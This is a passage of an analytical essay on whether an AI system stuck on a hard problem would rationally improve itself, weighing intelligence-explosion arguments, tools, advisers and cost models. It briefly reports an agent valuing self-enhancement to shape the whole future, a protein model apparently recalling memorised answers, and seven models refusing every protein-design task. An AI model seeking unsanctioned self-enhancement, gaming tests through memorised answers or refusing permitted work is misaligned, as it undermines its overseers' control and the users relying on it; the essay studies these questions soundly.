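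On the other hand, the limitation that stops a system from solving its problem can also stop it from improving itself. A system that fails because it plans badly will also plan its own redesign badly, and one that lacks the computing power to solve the problem may also lack the computing power to retrain itself. Testing the changes may not help either. A theorem prover can confirm that a rewrite helps with theorems it can already prove, but those results may be a poor guide to whether the rewrite will help with the theorem it can't.

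Chalmers considers the relation between intelligence and design the crux of the debate. His argument for an intelligence explosion needs a *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He says the thesis might fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems are not better designers, or because returns diminish, so that a 10% gain allows the next generation a gain of only 5%, and the one after that 2.5%. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers repeated a parody of his argument from a teacher who had heard him speak. In the parody, a superteacher could teach others to be even better teachers, so there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Chalmers thought the comparison deserved reflection, because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils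 who are 10% better at teaching.

Diminishing returns would end an intelligence explosion, but they would not necessarily defeat the shortfall argument. If the first round of self-improvement makes a system 10% more intelligent and each later round gives half the percentage gain of the one before, the total gain approaches about 21%. A system that needs to be 15% more intelligent to solve X will reach that level after two rounds, but one that needs to be 50% more intelligent never will.

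*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes calculations by the writer Ramez Naam that lead to a similar result. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, Naam wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. He seems to have taken the square root of the AI's intelligence, since the square root of 2 is about 1.41, or 70% of 2. But by that rule, a team of intelligence 1 could design only an AI of intelligence 1, so it could never have built one twice as intelligent as itself.

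In a later post, Naam assumed more consistently that an entity of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. Difficulty here is the square of the intelligence being created, so the first designer can handle a difficulty of 4. If this limit rises in proportion to the designer's intelligence, the second can handle 8 and create an AI of intelligence 2.83. The next generations reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series approaches 4 without passing it. With these numbers, a system of intelligence 1 could eventually solve a problem that requires 3, but never one that requires 5. *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that Naam holds computing resources fixed, whereas a capable system could acquire more. That would raise the ceiling, but through added resources as well as better design.

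### The bootstrap fallacy

Before language models, most of the evidence about whether machines can improve themselves came from programs that were built to do so and stalled. Some AI researchers concluded from this record that nobody could build a machine that learns and improves itself indefinitely, and they called the opposite belief the "bootstrap fallacy." Hall's 2007 paper examines their claim. Hall calls the ability they denied *universality*, meaning a level of capability from which a program can improve itself without limit. He points out that reaching human-level AI would not settle whether this is possible. If people can build a machine equal to themselves, that machine can presumably build another one like it, but it doesn't follow that people or the machine can build something better.

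Hall gives three arguments against universality. The first is that chimpanzees are intelligent and learn, yet will never create even a chimpanzee-level AI, "no matter how long they work on it". Similarly, people learn fast in childhood and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world, without any runaway growth in intelligence.

The history of AI research gives another reason to doubt that a limited system could improve itself. Self-improvement was on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field, and researchers pursued it for decades. Their programs either learned from experience within a narrow area or were general but "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko came closest to the learning researchers wanted. They seemed to work well at first, but then stopped making progress.

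The remaining argument against universality is theoretical. Any learner has to favour some explanations over others, and this preference is called its *inductive bias*. A weak bias lets a learner handle many kinds of problems, but makes it too slow for all but small ones. A learner fast enough to be useful therefore needs a stronger bias, which limits its generality.

On the other side, Hall cites Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, an ideal method that finds every regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but there seems to be no barrier to better and better approximations, so Hall thinks no theorem can prove that machines must stop at some fixed level. This argument is weaker than it may sound, because the next approximation might need more computing power than the universe can supply.

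Hall's argument from evolution is more convincing. Evolution searches for useful structures, as AM did, and each structure it finds enlarges the space it has to search. If that growth explains why AM stalled, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, Hall infers that some technique keeps the search manageable as complexity grows, and that programmers might be able to copy it. But evolution had billions of years and a planet full of organisms, which a stuck system may not have.

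Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing case for universality. Individual scientists forget, grow old and become set in their ways, but science as a whole has kept learning, and he sees no upper bound to what it can learn. If we can build machines with human-level intelligence, we can build a community of them, so he concludes that universality is possible. He speculates that the average person may fall just short of it, since a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially.

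It is not clear how far this case extends to a single stuck system. Scientists have greatly improved their knowledge and instruments, but hardly their own brains, and they did it by disagreeing with each other over centuries. Hall himself says that human-level AIs would need to reach the level of research scientists and form a community before unlimited improvement was possible. A software system could make a community by copying itself, but the copies would start with the same biases, and Hall values a community because it tries out many different biases.

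Some of his evidence is also out of date. He predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of the field. Language models now write a great deal of software, so early failures at automatic programming are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The argument from inductive bias doesn't depend on any particular technology, and it still holds.

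In any case, the shortfall argument doesn't depend on universality. A system that could improve itself tenfold and no further would commit the bootstrap fallacy if it expected to keep improving forever, but a tenfold improvement may be more than X requires. However, the early progress of AM and Eurisko gave no sign of how soon it would end, so a stuck system that has improved itself twice can't assume it can do so a third time.

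### Which systems could take this route

A system also has to notice that it is stuck and see that improving itself would help. A chess program that loses every game can't do this, because it only chooses its next move and has no representation of itself as a bad player. Bostrom says that, other things being equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental values it faces. For this reason, he concentrates on superintelligent agents, whose reasoning about means and ends would far exceed ours. The system in the shortfall argument is by definition less capable than its problem requires, so it may lack the intelligence to see that improving itself would help.

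If we pretend for a moment that capability is a single number, the conditions fit on one line. Let *c* be the system's present capability and *x* the capability that X requires. Let *r* be the capability at which a system can both see that it should improve itself and carry out the improvement, and let *m* be the highest capability it could reach in this way. Self-improvement will lead the system to X only if

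$$r \le c < x \le m$$

A system below *r* is too weak to see or take the route. A system at *x* or above solves the problem directly and no longer needs the route. The shortfall argument therefore applies only to systems from *r* up to *x*, and only if they can eventually reach X.

In Naam's second model, *m* is 4. Suppose that *r* is 1 and that the system also starts at 1. If X requires 3, the system can improve itself three times and solve it. If X requires 0.8, the system can already solve it without improving itself. If X requires 5, the system will run out of improvements before it can solve X. If *r* were 1.5, the system could not begin improving itself, however much it would have gained.

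The range can also be empty. Redesigning a mind is hard, so a system that could redesign itself could probably already solve most ordinary problems, such as drawing up a timetable. The argument is therefore strongest when X is harder than AI research, as proving the Riemann hypothesis may well be, but not so hard that the system runs out of improvements before it can solve X.

Where the range begins depends on more than the system's own talents. According to Chalmers, the process could in principle start with a system far below human level, but people remain the clearest example of a system with the capacity to create greater intelligence, and it is not obvious that anything less intelligent has it. Developers could lower *r*, however. If they give a system its own training code, a set of tests and instructions for using both, it needs much less insight to make a better version of itself.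 (It might still hesitate to trust that version with its goal.)

A system can be more capable in some ways than in others, so it can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, a system that was excellent at programming but understood its own failures poorly would be able to improve itself but would never see the need. Many people have the opposite problem and know exactly what they are bad at but have no idea how to get better.

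### "Impossible" and "too hard for me"

A system acts on its beliefs about whether X is within reach, and those beliefs may be wrong. If it wrongly believes that a better version of itself could solve an impossible problem, it may try to improve itself, and no amount of improvement will end the search. It may also give up on a problem it could have solved by improving itself, because it wrongly believes the problem is impossible.

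Such mistakes are hard to avoid because, as with Minsky's machine, a long and fruitless search looks much the same in both cases. Determining whether a system's search will eventually end is a case of the halting problem, which no general method can solve.

A proof of impossibility would settle the matter, and mathematicians have found one for some problems. Such proofs are rare because they have to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (2025), Allender and Williams examined a published claim about SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The claim was that no method can do much better than trying all the choices. They objected that the argument for it made an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms. A stuck system could make the same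 mistake if it took the failure of every method it knows as proof that no method works.

The later history of subset sum shows how long this kind of uncertainty can last, even among experts. For decades after 1974, nobody improved on Horowitz and Sahni's 2ⁿᐟ² steps for the hardest lists of numbers. For random lists, however, *Beating Meet-in-the-Middle for Subset Balancing Problems* (2025) recounts how researchers lowered the exponent from n/2 to about 0.337n and then to 0.283n. For 80 numbers, ignoring smaller factors, that reduces the work from about a trillion steps to about six and a half million.

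Progress on the hardest lists was much slower. In *Subset Sum in Time 2^{n/2}/poly(n)*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2023) reported what they believed was the first speedup for these lists, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of n, the length of the list. Ignoring constants, that factor is about nine for 80 numbers. In November 2025, *Beating Meet-in-the-Middle for Subset Balancing Problems* still called it a major open question whether any method could lower the exponent itself.

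Within a year, *Subset Sum via Partial Match* (2026) reported a method that takes fewer than 2ⁿᐟ² steps. It reduces the exponent by less than one part in 100,000, which would save under 0.02% of the steps for 80 numbers, so it has no practical value at that size. But it shows that 2ⁿᐟ² was not a real limit, even though capable people had failed to improve on it for half a century. A system that had concluded otherwise in 2025 would have been wrong. So far, it would also have been wrong to expect a better reasoner to make the problem easy.

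A system can still learn something from its failures. Suppose it starts out thinking that X has a 50% chance of being impossible, and that if X is possible, each major improvement has a 50% chance of being enough. After three improvements without success, it should put the probability that X is impossible at 89%. After ten, it should put it above 99.9%, though it will never reach certainty. The weak point is the chance assigned to each improvement, because the system has to guess how much it would help with a problem the system doesn't yet know how to solve.

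## Other ways to get past a problem that is too hard

According to premise 5, a system pursuing a goal adopts the means the goal requires. Self-improvement might work without being required, because something else might work too. Suppose a chat model has to predict how a protein folds. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the model has to work out from their order what three-dimensional shape the chain folds into.

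*Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave this task to four chat models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the protein's real shape. The chat models averaged between 0.147 and 0.224 on three sets of proteins, not much better than a chain with random turns, which scored about 0.14. ESMFold, a program that only predicts protein shapes, averaged between 0.75 and 0.90 on the same proteins.

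A chat model that cannot solve its problem has at least nine options besides improving itself. Some need only what the system already has, and others bring in something from outside. The physicist Max Tegmark makes a similar distinction in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He writes that, to achieve its goals, an AI would want better hardware, better software and a better model of the world, and would want to keep those goals as it becomes more capable. Under better hardware, he includes both making better use of present resources and acquiring more.

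### Using what it already has

The simplest option is to spend more time on the problem. Calpha is a chat model that Liu and colleagues connected to parts of specialised protein programs and trained to fold proteins. On 155 protein segments from CASP16, a prediction contest, its average score was 0.635 with one attempt at each. When it made 16 attempts and kept the one most similar to the others, the average was 0.642. Choosing the best of the 16 by comparing them with the real shape would have raised it only to 0.679, while ESMFold scored 0.762. Extra attempts help only if some are much better than the rest and the system can tell which.

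An AI system could also split the problem into parts. Many proteins consist of domains, sections that fold more or less independently. On another set of proteins, Calpha averaged about 0.82 on chains of up to 600 amino acids but only 0.54 on the twelve longer chains, so it might do better on a long chain by predicting each domain separately. It would still have to determine where each domain begins and ends and how the domains fit together. Splitting a problem helps only if the system can solve the parts, so the chat models could not gain much this way, because they failed even on short chains.

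An approximate answer can work surprisingly well. For example, the system could copy the shape of the most similar protein whose shape is already known. On a set of 200 proteins, 184 of which had a known relative, copying averaged 0.844, compared with 0.900 for Calpha. On the CASP16 segments, copying averaged only 0.469. A rough shape may be enough to guess what a protein does, but a chemist who wants a drug to fit into a small pocket needs an accurate one.

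Sometimes the system can reach its goal without doing X. If a biologist only wants to know whether a drug blocks the protein, she may be able to find out with a laboratory test, without anyone predicting the protein's shape. If someone has already measured the shape, the system can look it up or remember it. Liu and colleagues found that 15 of the 200 proteins appeared word for word in the public training data of BioMatrix, a language model for proteins. BioMatrix averaged 0.96 on those 15 and 0.28 on the others, presumably because it had memorised the answers. Recalling the answer is a good solution if the biologist wants the shape, but it is cheating if she is testing the model's ability to predict.

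Finally, the system can give up. The four chat models rarely did, and returned readable coordinates for 707 of 720 requests, but the prompt asked only for coordinates and did little to encourage refusal. If the model's goal is to help the biologist, telling her at once to use ESMFold would be better than giving her a useless shape. Giving up may be the best choice for a system with other work to do, though it makes no sense for one whose only goal is to fold this one protein.

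### Bringing in something from outside

As with the subset sum problem, more computing power often achieves little without a better method. Even if each amino acid could sit in only three positions, a chain of 100 would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, far too many to check one by one. Computing power helps more when the system already has a method that works but is slow.

Information can make a much larger difference. Programs that predict protein shapes often use an alignment, which sets out the sequences of related proteins side by side. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded shape. Liu and colleagues tested one such program, OpenDDE, on 334 proteins. Without any change to the program, its average score rose from 0.438 with the sequence alone to 0.938 with an alignment. This gain is probably larger than information usually provides,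 since OpenDDE may depend on alignments more than other programs do. ESMFold, for example, scored 0.869 on the same set without one.

A chat model can also use a tool, which here means running ESMFold and reporting the result. A tool can save a system from having to learn something. *T1* (2025), a paper on small language models, proves this for the simple case of checking whether a + b = c. To make almost no errors without help, a model must in effect memorise the whole table of sums, but if it has a calculator, its parameters need not store any of the table. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) claims more broadly that tools let a fixed model reach solutions it could not reach by writing text alone on the same budget.

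The remaining option is to ask or hire someone more capable. Bostrom acknowledged this in his argument for cognitive enhancement. He wrote that an agent with reliable expert advice "may have little need for its own intelligence and knowledge" and may be indifferent to having more of them. If intelligence uses up resources, he added, an agent might even prefer less. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

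In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) measured how much advice from a stronger model helps a cheaper one. They gave software repair tasks to Gemini 3 Flash, which could consult Gemini 3.1 Pro up to four times per task, with a separate controller deciding when. Flash solved 18% of the tasks alone and 48% with advice, while Pro solved 62% alone. Advice therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap without any change to Flash, and the run cost less than half as much as using Pro throughout.

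Bostrom's exception requires reliable advice, but the worse an agent would do alone, the less reliable the advice has to be. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) gives a rule for language models that compares a model's chance of answering correctly alone with its chance if it consults others, which depends on how far it can trust them. Suppose that trustworthy advice leads to a correct answer 80% of the time, that worthless advice lowers the model's own accuracy by ten percentage points, and that accuracy rises linearly between the two as trust increases. A model that would be right 70% of the time alone should then consult only if its trust in the advice is above 50%, while for a model that would be right 20% of the time, the threshold is about 14%.

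The system in the shortfall argument is at the far end of this scale because it is certain to fail at X alone. Bad advice cannot lower its chance of success, so even a poor adviser is worth trying unless the advice takes too many resources or is harmful in some other way. So the shortfall that is supposed to force the system to improve itself is also a reason to ask for help.

Liu and colleagues did try improving the chat model, although the model neither chose nor carried out the training. They trained all the parameters of the model, Qwen3.5-9B, mostly on protein tasks, and then connected it to SimpleFold, a public folding program. The resulting system, Calpha, scored 0.635 on the CASP16 segments, while SimpleFold on its own scored 0.704. The training also reduced the chat model's accuracy on a set of general questions from 77.4% to 70.3%. If the chat model had run SimpleFold as a tool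 instead, it would have produced better shapes and lost none of its general ability.

Training does not always have this side effect. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, trained a small set of added parameters in the same chat model on 1,000 proteins. Scores for predicted shapes rose to 2.7 to 3.5 times those of the original model, and average accuracy on ten tests of spatial, scientific and other reasoning rose from 45.1% to 48.3%. Because the gain extended beyond proteins, this comes closer to the self-improvement that the shortfall argument needs. A system that expected such a gain would have a reason to train itself even if it had a folding program, but that reason would be the wider benefit, not the protein it was stuck on.

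### Where the system ends

A defender of the shortfall argument could reply that using a tool is a kind of self-improvement, because the chat model with ESMFold can do more than the chat model alone. Whether this reply works depends on whether ESMFold counts as part of the AI system.

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, gave the best-known argument for a wide boundary. They proposed that if something in the world does a job we would call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, whereas imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players also use the button to find out whether a shape will fit, which they would otherwise have to work out in their heads.

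Clark and Chalmers's most famous example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. They add that a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator could play the same part as the notebook.

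If every calculator, notebook and hired expert counts as part of the system, then nearly every successful way around X counts as self-improvement. The conclusion of the shortfall argument is then only that a stuck system will try to get unstuck, which is true but uninformative, like the trivial reading of premise 3. If the system is defined more narrowly, the conclusion is informative, but self-improvement is only one of many options.

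Clark and Chalmers count a tool as part of a person's mind only under certain conditions. Otto's notebook counts because he nearly always consults it, can easily get at it and trusts what he finds there. It may also matter that he accepted each entry when he wrote it down. They say a guidebook he consulted once would be much less likely to count. By the same standard, ESMFold might become part of a chat model that ran it for every question about proteins, but not of one that ran it once. Even permanent access to ESMFold would not be self-improvement in the sense used here, because that requires better performance across many tasks and ESMFold only predicts protein structures. Settling for a rough shape or giving up adds nothing to the system, whether or not its tools count as part of it.

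*The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) shows how the conditions can fail for a language model's notebook. GPT-4o-mini looked up entries in a store of 500 items, with ten items to a page. It read a median of 21 pages to find an entry when the items were in random order, but only one page when it had an index, though the model itself was the same. When the entries were familiar encyclopedia facts, however, the model tended to skip the index and answer from memory, often using enormous numbers of tokens. Otto would hardly ever skip his notebook, so the model's notebook has a weaker claim to be part of the model than Otto's has to be part of him.

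Some philosophers reject the wide boundary. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) recounts an objection by Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa that a connection to a resource, however fast, reliable or close, cannot show that the resource is part of the thinking rather than an input to it. Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, is more willing to extend the mind but also requires more than a connection. For an AI assistant to become part of its user's thinking, the two must adapt to each other, among other conditions. ESMFold would not meet this condition as part of a chat model, because it stays the same whoever uses it.

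If a chat model can no longer predict how proteins fold once ESMFold is taken away, that does not show that ESMFold was outside the system. Clark and Chalmers point out that removing part of a person's brain also lowers their competence.

The boundary between a system and its tools can also move. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images with the help of tools and measured how much the tools improved its accuracy. The improvement peaked at 6.4 percentage points early in training and later fell to 3.6, even though the model's score with tools had kept rising for a time. The model had probably learned to do part of the tools' work itself. For some tools, it makes little practical difference whether the system uses them or does their work internally. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) proves that a certain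 type of sequence model can replace any suitably limited tool with a little extra memory of its own. If the tool's memory has 1,024 possible states, ten extra bits plus a small constant are enough. No finite memory can replace an unlimited tape for notes, however.

Calpha is a borderline case. When the chat model produces a special marker, SimpleFold's structure-predicting component runs on the chat model's internal states. Liu and colleagues say that this involves no tool call, but the component is a public program whose parameters they left unchanged. The predicted shape is the same whether we call the component a tool or a part of the system. But the shortfall argument has to keep the boundary between the system and its tools fixed. If the boundary is wide when the defender shows that the system must improve itself, and narrow when critics worry about a system that rewrites its own mind,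 they are discussing different systems.

### When the substitutes run out

A more promising reply is that alternatives exist but become scarcer as problems get harder. Copying a known shape works only for a protein with a known relative. ESMFold is available only because people built it, after others had spent decades measuring protein shapes. If nobody has solved a certain kind of problem, there may be no program to run, no expert to ask and nothing to look up.

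Advice is limited in the same way. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) recommends that developers let a cheap model do a task and consult a stronger one, much as Sowietzki and colleagues did. But Anthropic's documentation, *Advisor tool*, says this suits a task less well if every step needs the stronger model's full capability. It then makes more sense for the stronger model to do the work. The most capable system has no stronger adviser to consult, although it may still learn from specialists in particular fields. Bostrom's exception therefore helps a superintelligence much less than it helps a chat model.

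Choosing among the alternatives also takes some intelligence. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on protein design with specialised programs such as AlphaFold 3. Seven refused every task, and the others differed widely in how well they selected and used the programs. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (Teneggi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) found that careful prompting alone often failed to get a language model to operate Rosetta, a complex protein design program. When the researchers built an environment that made Rosetta easier to operate, the model matched specialised programs and human experts.

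That result also suggests an answer to the point about choosing. The intelligence needed to use a substitute does not have to come from the stuck system. Teneggi and colleagues supplied it through the environment. Language models are poor at noticing where their own reasoning fails, so Sowietzki and colleagues had a separate controller decide when the cheap model should seek advice. Deciding when to ask for help may take far less intelligence than solving the problem, since their controller was a table covering only 24 situations, such as "late in the task, with an error, and no advice so far". It learned from the results of past tasks when advice was worth its price, and no other method they tested solved more tasks for the same money or less.

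A system may also be able to build the tool it lacks without improving itself. For example, a program that predicts how one family of proteins folds might be hard to build, but it would not make its builder better at anything else or take over its builder's goal as a successor would.

The reply does establish that a system's reason to improve itself tends to grow as its problem gets harder, because fewer of the alternatives work and those that remain become less reliable. But the reason does not grow without limit, since self-improvement can run out too. As before, let *x* be the capability that the problem requires and *m* the most the system can reach by improving itself. If *s* is the most it can reach in any other way, self-improvement is necessary only if

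$$s < x \le m$$

If *m* is again 4 and *s* is 2, the system can solve a problem that requires 1.5 either by improving itself or in another way. It can solve a problem that requires 3 only by improving itself. If a new program or a better adviser raises *s* to 4, self-improvement is no longer necessary for any problem, even though the system itself has not changed. ESMFold has already made self-improvement unnecessary for the chat model with the protein problem.

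## When improving first is worth its cost

Even when self-improvement is the only way to solve a problem, a system may do better to leave it unsolved. Most systems have other tasks, and the time, electricity and hardware that a redesign requires may be more useful for those.

### What improving first has to beat

Suppose that a system can do one of three things with the coming month. It can try X as it is, improve itself and then try X, or do something else. Improving first is the best of the three only if

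$$s\,q\,V - k > p\,V \quad\text{and}\quad s\,q\,V - k > W$$

The letters have new meanings here:

- *V* is the value of solving X, judged by the system's own goals.
- *p* is the chance that the system solves X without improving.
- *s* is the chance that the attempt at improvement works.
- *q* is the chance that the improved system then solves X.
- *k* is what the attempt costs in electricity, hardware and harmful side effects, including the risk that the improved system will pursue a different goal.
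- *W* is the value of the best other use of the same month, after its own costs.

(Strictly, a system whose improvement fails could still try X as it is, which adds (1 − s)pV to the value of improving first. That term is zero if the system has no chance of solving X unaided.)

In the shortfall argument, the system cannot solve X, so *p* is zero and trying X without improving first has no value. But this does not change *W*. A system that cannot prove a certain theorem may still be very good at translating contracts, and if it spends a month improving itself, it gives up a month of translation.

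Suppose solving X is worth 100, the improvement has a 30% chance of working, the improved system would have a 50% chance of solving X, and the attempt uses resources worth 5. Improving first is then worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 − 5, or 10. If the other work is worth 12, the system should do the other work. If solving X is worth 200 instead, improving first is worth 25, so the system should improve first. The two options are equal when solving X is worth about 113.

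So whether a system that cannot solve X has good reason to improve itself depends on numbers that are not in the shortfall argument, and some of them are hard to know. If the improvement has a 40% chance of working instead of 30%, improving first is worth 15 even at the lower value of X, and the decision reverses.

A higher value of X strengthens the case for improvement over unrelated work, but not over other ways of solving X. Suppose a specialised program, like the ones that predict protein shapes, had a 90% chance of solving X and used almost no resources. *W* is then about 90 when X is worth 100, and about 180 when X is worth 200. Improving first is worth 10 in the first case and 25 in the second, so doubling the value of X increases its shortfall from about 80 to about 155.

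The inequality is easiest to satisfy for a system like Minsky's machine, whose only goal is a proof. Other work has no value to it, so if it also has no other way to get the proof, *W* is zero and any improvement that returns more than it uses up is worth attempting. Bostrom describes another favourable case, an agent with fairly unbounded goals that is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Cognitive enhancement might let it shape the whole future according to its preferences, so he concludes that "at least in this special case" a rational agent would value enhancement very highly. *V* is then so large that ordinary resource use and the value of ordinary work hardly matter, but most systems with a hard problem are not in that position.

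### One hard problem or many easy ones

The inequality includes only the improvement's benefit for X, but self-improvement also helps with other tasks, and that benefit may matter more. Suppose an improvement costs 40 and gains 2 on every problem the system handles afterwards. The total gain equals the cost after 20 problems and exceeds it after that, so a system that will handle only ten problems should not make the improvement.

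*Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) gives a general formula for the value of adding a capability to an agent. The capability it considers is planning a solution before carrying it out. If problems do not affect one another, the value is the time the agent will operate, multiplied by the rate at which problems arrive and the average gain per problem. If an improvement uses up 40 units of value and then gains 2 units per problem, it breaks even after 20 problems, which takes two months at ten problems a month but 20 years at one a year.

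This makes a single hard problem a weaker reason to improve than many future problems, even easy ones. If X is the only problem the system will face, the value of solving X has to justify all the resources the improvement uses.

Discounting weakens Omohundro's argument from a long future. If the system counts each gain as worth 1% less than the one before, the improvement takes 23 problems to break even instead of 20. If it counts each gain as worth 5% less, the gains add up to just under 40 however long the system runs, so the improvement never breaks even. This happens because the investment comes before the gains. Discounting does not rule out a project merely because all of it lies far in the future. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that sends out probes to collect resources. The agent discounts the resources gained from a distant launch, but it discounts the resources spent on the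 launch by the same factor.

Economists have studied the same decision in people. Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, modelled a person who divides each year between earning money and acquiring skill. Learning has two costs, the pay the person gives up and the price of things like books and tuition, which correspond roughly to *W* and *k*. The value of one more unit of skill at time *t* is

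$$P(t) = \frac{a}{r+\delta}\left(1 - e^{-(r+\delta)(T-t)}\right)$$

where *a* is what a unit of skill earns in a year, *r* is the interest rate, δ (delta) is the rate at which skills deteriorate, and *T* is the date of retirement. Suppose a unit of skill earns $1,000 a year, the interest rate is 5% and skills deteriorate at 3% a year. With 40 years left to work, another unit is worth about $12,000. With ten years left it is worth $6,900, with one year left $960, and on the day of retirement nothing. Heckman (2022), in *Simple Model of Human Capital Formation*, reduces the model to two periods, and the person in it invests nothing in the second because you "can't take it with you".

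In the model, it may be best for young people to improve first, spending all their time learning and earning nothing, because they have a long future and little skill. This resembles the shortfall argument, except that they go to school because the skills will be useful for decades, not because they have failed at anything in particular.

In the Ben-Porath model, once full-time learning ends, how much new skill is worth producing doesn't depend on how skilled a person already is. Taber (2015), in *Ben-Porath Model*, calls this "Ben-Porath neutrality". More skilled people learn more in an hour, but they also give up more pay for that hour, and the two effects cancel. Less skilled people still have to spend a larger share of their time to produce the same amount.

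Being unable to do something can still reduce how much work a system gives up to improve itself. A system that fails at everything gives up nothing while it retrains, just as an unemployed person gives up no wages by going back to school. But a system that fails only at X has to stop all its other work. The shortfall argument starts from a failure at X, which could describe either system.

The comparison with people is imperfect. Ben-Porath observes that people cannot buy skill as a finished product but have to take part in creating it, whereas a program may be able to keep working while a copy of it retrains, and so give up very little. But its developers may replace it long before a human career would end, which would leave it less time to benefit from the improvement.

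Intelligence also takes resources to run, which the Ben-Porath model leaves out. If the improved system in the earlier example uses an extra 0.5 in electricity on each problem, its net gain is 1.5 per problem, and it needs 27 problems to recover the 40. If it uses an extra 3, it is worse off on every problem than it was before, and it should go back to its old self even if the improvement took no resources. That explains why Bostrom's sea squirt digests part of its brain after it settles. That part has little left to do but would still need energy.

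### Waiting for a faster computer

A system that is too slow for X has a further option, which is to do nothing and let other people build faster computers. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out when this is the quickest way to finish. They were at an observatory in Arizona, and they assumed that the computing speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a job would take *N* months on today's computers and one waits *t* months before buying a computer and starting, the job ends at month

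$$t + \frac{N}{2^{t/18}}$$

Waiting one month makes the new computer about 4% faster. On a 10-month job, that saves less than half a month, so waiting delays the finish. On a 60-month job, it saves more than two months. The break-even length is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months, where ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. Any shorter job finishes soonest if it starts at once.

The best wait for a longer job is 26 × ln(*N*/26) months. For a 60-month job this is about 22 months. By then computers are 2.3 times as fast, so the job takes 26 months and ends at about month 48, a year earlier than if it had started at once. A 36-month wait would be too long, because the job would then take only 15 months but would not end until month 51.

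The effect occurs in practice. *Computational Asteroseismology* reports that soon after a research group finished building a specialised parallel machine, processor speeds quadrupled, and a new machine with only 16 processors could have matched it.

By this calculation, the subset sum search that would take 38 million years finishes soonest if one waits 36 years for faster hardware and then runs it for about two years. That assumes hardware speed will double 24 more times, which nobody can promise. Horowitz and Sahni's method needs only minutes on the original computer, so a system that took 30 years to think of it would still finish eight years before one that waited.

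Waiting and improving both delay the start of work on X and make that work go faster. But waiting takes no effort. Gottbrath and colleagues suggest spending the time at the beach, and a system that waits can do other work instead. A system that makes itself faster gives up that other work to do the improving. Suppose it could raise its own speed at exactly the rate in the formula, as long as it worked on nothing else. It would finish the 60-month job at month 48, the same as a system that waited, but the system that waited would also have done 22 months of other work.

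Improving is also riskier than waiting, because an attempt can fail, while computers get faster whether or not the system does anything. So when other people's progress is fast, a system has less reason to improve itself. If speed doubled every six months, the threshold would fall from 26 months to under nine, and many more jobs would be worth postponing. Self-improvement is the better choice only when nobody else is likely to supply what the system lacks, which may well be true of a new method for an obscure problem.

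### How long to go on improving

A system that decides to improve itself must also decide when to stop. Horvitz and Breese found that if the only aim is to finish as soon as possible, a system should stop preparing when another hour of preparation would save only an hour of work. They were writing about planning the solution to a single problem, but the rule applies to anything that makes later work faster.

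Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and each hour the system spends improving itself adds its original speed to its current speed. After *t* hours of improvement, the job takes 100/(1 + *t*) hours. The first hour of improvement saves 50 hours of work and the second saves about 17. The ninth saves 1.1 hours, but the tenth would save only 0.9, less than the hour it takes, so the system should stop after nine. The job then takes 10 hours, for a total of 19 instead of 100. If the job originally took only one hour, the system should not improve itself first.

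Whether improvement is optional, necessary or useless depends on the deadline. If this system has 120 hours, it can do the job either way. If it has 50 hours, it will miss the deadline unless it improves itself or finds help. If it has 15 hours, improving itself won't let it meet the deadline, because it needs at least 19 hours in total, however it divides its time. The shortfall argument applies in the 50-hour case.

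Many problems have no fixed deadline, but each delay makes the outcome worse. Horvitz and Breese use the example of a doctor who could make a better diagnosis by thinking longer while the patient gets worse. In their calculation, the answer improves quickly at first and then levels off, while each second of delay subtracts a fixed amount from its value. If a perfect answer is worth 1 and each second subtracts 0.04, the best time to stop is after 9.16 seconds. Doubling the loss to 0.08 per second cuts the best thinking time by about three-quarters, to 2.23 seconds. At 0.1 per second, it is better not to start thinking at all.

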